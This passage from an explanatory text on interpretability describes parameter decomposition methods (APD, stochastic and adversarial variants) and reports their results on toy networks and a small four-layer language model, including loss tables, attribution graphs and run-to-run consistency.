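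The components don't have to be perpendicular, so APD can handle superposition. Braun and colleagues tested it on a toy network that represents five inputs in two dimensions. A singular value decomposition can split that network's weight matrix into at most two parts, but APD found five, one for each input. Their directions were almost exactly right, but they were about 11% too small.

### A mechanism spread over two layers

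To test whether APD can find a mechanism that crosses layers, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 100 inputs and two MLP layers of 25 neurons each. The network has to output x + ReLU(x) for every input x. It has 50 neurons for these 100 functions, so the functions share neurons, and a single function can use neurons in both layers.

APD started with 200 components, so half could go unused. Most of the useful ones each computed the function for one input, using the neurons in both layers that the original network used for that function. The result was less clean than for a similar one-layer network. More components handled two inputs, and APD split some functions among several components.

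APD is impractical for larger networks. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case the total grows with the square of the number of parameters. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings. The number of active components, *k*, is especially hard to set because nobody knows the right value for a real model in advance. APD is also less neutral between layers than intended. It measures the rank of each matrix separately, so a computation spread over two layers can count as more complex than the same computation in one layer. The simplicity loss then penalises mechanisms that span layers, which the method is supposed to keep whole.

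### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by using much smaller parts. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces called subcomponents,

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. A matrix that connects 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its subcomponents needs only 3,840 numbers. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, which again allows for superposition.

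SPD also replaces the fixed *k* and the gradient estimates. For every input, small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number *g* from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 shrinks by a random amount. The masked network has to match the original output, and a penalty on *g* pushes as many importances as possible towards zero.

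Random masks are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts together. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, so with that test alone, both could be classed as unimportant. Random masks scale the two by different amounts, so they no longer cancel. If the two add 5 and −5 to a score, masks of 0.9 and 0.2 leave 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 instead of 0, and the output is wrong.

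SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder ones that APD could hardly handle, including a deeper network with functions spread across layers. But each SPD subcomponent lies within a single matrix, so a mechanism that crosses layers is again split into several pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues could group the pieces easily because they knew the right answer for each toy network, but grouping them in a language model is a separate problem.

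### Decomposing a whole language model

In May 2026, a team led by Goodfire extended the method to a language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, calling the new version adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The model was the four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer from their transcoder tests. They decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million weights.

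The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and about 10,000 stayed in use. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero, with per-layer counts ranging from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last. These counts add across layers instead of multiplying. All 38,912 subcomponents take about 121 million numbers to store, whereas as many APD components would take about 1.1 trillion.

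The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents in place. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
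| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the roughly 205 subcomponents that supposedly matter on a token, the model predicts no better than it did after an eighth of its training. The researchers say they could easily have trained for near-perfect scores on the last two rows, but that this would have shown little, because a decomposition can reach such scores without capturing more of the model's computation.

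The comparison with transcoders covers only the MLP layers. With all four replaced, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with standard training and the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting those parts. That advantage disappeared when the team also trained the transcoders on the model's final output. However, VPD was much more consistent than the transcoders that had learned to compensate for one another's errors. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 whether the researchers replaced one MLP or all four, and whether or not later layers received the errors of earlier ones. VPD uses a subset of the model's own weights with the model's own nonlinearities, so its computation can differ less from the model's than a transcoder's can.

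### Searching for the worst ablation

If 205 of 9,972 subcomponents matter on a token, the other 9,767 can be switched on or off in 2⁹⁷⁶⁷ combinations. Ideally, none of these combinations would change the output. This method avoids the exponentially long description that path expansion produces, but checking every combination would still take exponentially many tests. Random masks test typical combinations but can miss rare ones that change the output a lot.

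VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks of the unimportant subcomponents to make the output as wrong as possible. The subcomponents are trained to keep the output right anyway. Without the adversary, a decomposition could act as a lookup table, with a separate component for each training text that produces the right output on that text and counts as important only there. It would reproduce every training output without explaining anything about the network. The adversary would break this lookup table by switching on components that belong to other texts.

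Explanations that survive the adversary can also be combined. If one set of components explains one text and a second set explains another, a network with both sets should still work on both texts. Someone could then build an account of a whole domain from explanations of single prompts. Attribution graphs don't guarantee this. As a partial check, the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold. VPD kept using about 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count, while the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number available.

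The decomposition withstands only a weak adversary. The next table shows the KL divergence from the original model's predictions as the adversary takes more steps. Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Complete robustness might be the wrong target, because superposition makes inactive mechanisms add a little noise to the output. As with the leftovers in the max-of-K models, the noise mostly cancels, but an adversary can stop it from cancelling by removing only the parts that push the output one way. To limit this, the researchers' main test makes the adversary use one set of masks for a whole batch of texts, so it can't tune them to the noise on each text. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations to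 add up, so the method's most attractive promise is still unproved.

### From "princess" to "her"

After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* traces this prediction with an attribution graph of 150 subcomponents, which the researchers found by looking for the smallest set that still predicts "her" under attack. The two strongest routes are easy to follow:

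1. At "princess", subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to female words. Attention in the last layer carries this information to "lost", where another subcomponent promotes "her". The query and key subcomponents involved are active on almost every token, so the model looks back at the previous word whatever it is.
2. At "lost", subcomponents in the first and third MLP layers detect a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

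Removing the attention subcomponent that promotes "her" changes the model's top prediction to "his". The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the first graph. The graphs also include the subcomponents that determine where the model attends, whereas the original attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku treated attention patterns as fixed.

Pruning without the adversary finds a circuit of only six subcomponents, almost exactly those on the two routes. This circuit predicts "her" with a probability of 0.895 when everything else is removed, which is higher than the full model's probability. An adversary that partly restores the missing subcomponents can push the small circuit's probability below 0.0005, but it can lower the probability for the graph of 150 only to 0.443. The small circuit can produce the answer, but it leaves out whatever stops the rest of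 the model from producing a different one.

The second case is clearer evidence that small circuits mislead. After "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ordinary pruning gives a circuit of 14 subcomponents that leaves out attention in the second layer. Yet when the researchers removed that layer's relevant attention outputs from the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. The larger graph, with 158 subcomponents, includes this attention step, which brings some information about the open bracket to "v" and helps trigger a more specific search for an opening bracket in the third layer. The smaller circuit omits this real intermediate step, much as the cross-layer transcoder omitted one in the hand-built Boolean network.

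These graphs trace the route from input to output, but each covers only one prompt, and the researchers didn't try to explain all of the 150 or so subcomponents in each graph. They also stress that you can't compute the model's output from a graph alone. An edge records how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that prompt, but not the rule that connects them.

Editing the model is a more direct test of whether the subcomponents do what they seem to do. The researchers chose a case that looked easy, a subcomponent in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They redirected its output towards the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects than the edit. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples did less damage than the edit near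 the emoticons but more elsewhere.

### Grouping the pieces across layers

To recover mechanisms that span several matrices, VPD groups subcomponents that tend to matter on the same tokens. The grouping algorithm minimises the length of a description,

Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ),

where *k* is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group *i* matters and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Merging two subcomponents saves the cost of naming them separately, but a reader then has to consider both whenever either one matters. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the algorithm would merge two equally common subcomponents if each mattered on more than about 60% of the tokens where the other did.

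One of the resulting groups combines a subcomponent from the second layer's attention with two from the third's, and all three respond mainly to left angle brackets. Parameter decomposition was meant to find units like this, but the researchers seldom used the groups because they hadn't tuned α carefully and single subcomponents were usually interpretable without grouping. The algorithm also compares importances only at the same token. An induction head depends on one step at an earlier token and another at a later one, so the algorithm could fail to group the parts of the best-known mechanism that crosses layers.

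### Interference, interactions and tuning

Splitting a network's parameters still leaves interference. Subcomponents have virtual weights between them, as transcoder features do, and thousands of them share a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so many of these weights must be interference. The attribution graphs filter out much of it by leaving out subcomponents that don't matter on the prompt, but this doesn't produce a readable list of connections that holds for every input.

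Inside an MLP, subcomponents also interact through the neurons, so one subcomponent's effect depends on the others. In a rough measurement on the first layer, most pairs interacted weakly. The strong interactions were mostly within groups or involved a few subcomponents that interact with nearly all the others. The second layer had many more strong interactions, and the researchers suspect that layer's decomposition is partly faulty.

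Applying the method to a new model still usually means tuning six settings, three of which typically need extensive work. If the penalty on importance is too high, the decomposition collapses, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents stay active. Predicting the importances also requires a separate transformer, which by its published dimensions has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The researchers expect larger models to need larger predictors. They have so far decomposed only small models, and their results don't show whether the number of active subcomponents would stay manageable in a network with dozens of layers.

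### Whether one decomposition is the right one

If a network has a definite set of mechanisms, repeated runs of a good method should find the same ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares VPD runs from different random starts by pairing each subcomponent with its closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions subcomponents write and 0.52 for the directions they read. For complete subcomponents, it was only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 with their usual training, but 0.44 when trained on the model's final output, as VPD is.

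Lee Sharkey and the rest of the team behind this analysis doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. They think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all of them mechanistically faithful. They reason that networks seem to learn well partly because many different settings of the weights are good solutions, and there may also be many good ways to divide those weights.

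Some disagreement between runs would be harmless. A matrix that copies a two-dimensional signal can be written as the sum of a horizontal piece and a vertical piece, or of two diagonal pieces. Two runs could produce different pairs and still describe the same mechanism, and grouping each pair would give identical components. However, grouping barely helped. The grouped components had an average similarity of only 0.32 across runs. The researchers hadn't tuned the grouping, which could account for some of the low similarity.

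The lack of a unique answer matters less for predicting or editing a model's behavior than for listing its mechanisms. Two different decompositions could both be useful if they led to the same predictions about the effects of changing the weights. The researchers compared the directions of the subcomponents across runs, but not the circuits or the predictions that follow from them.
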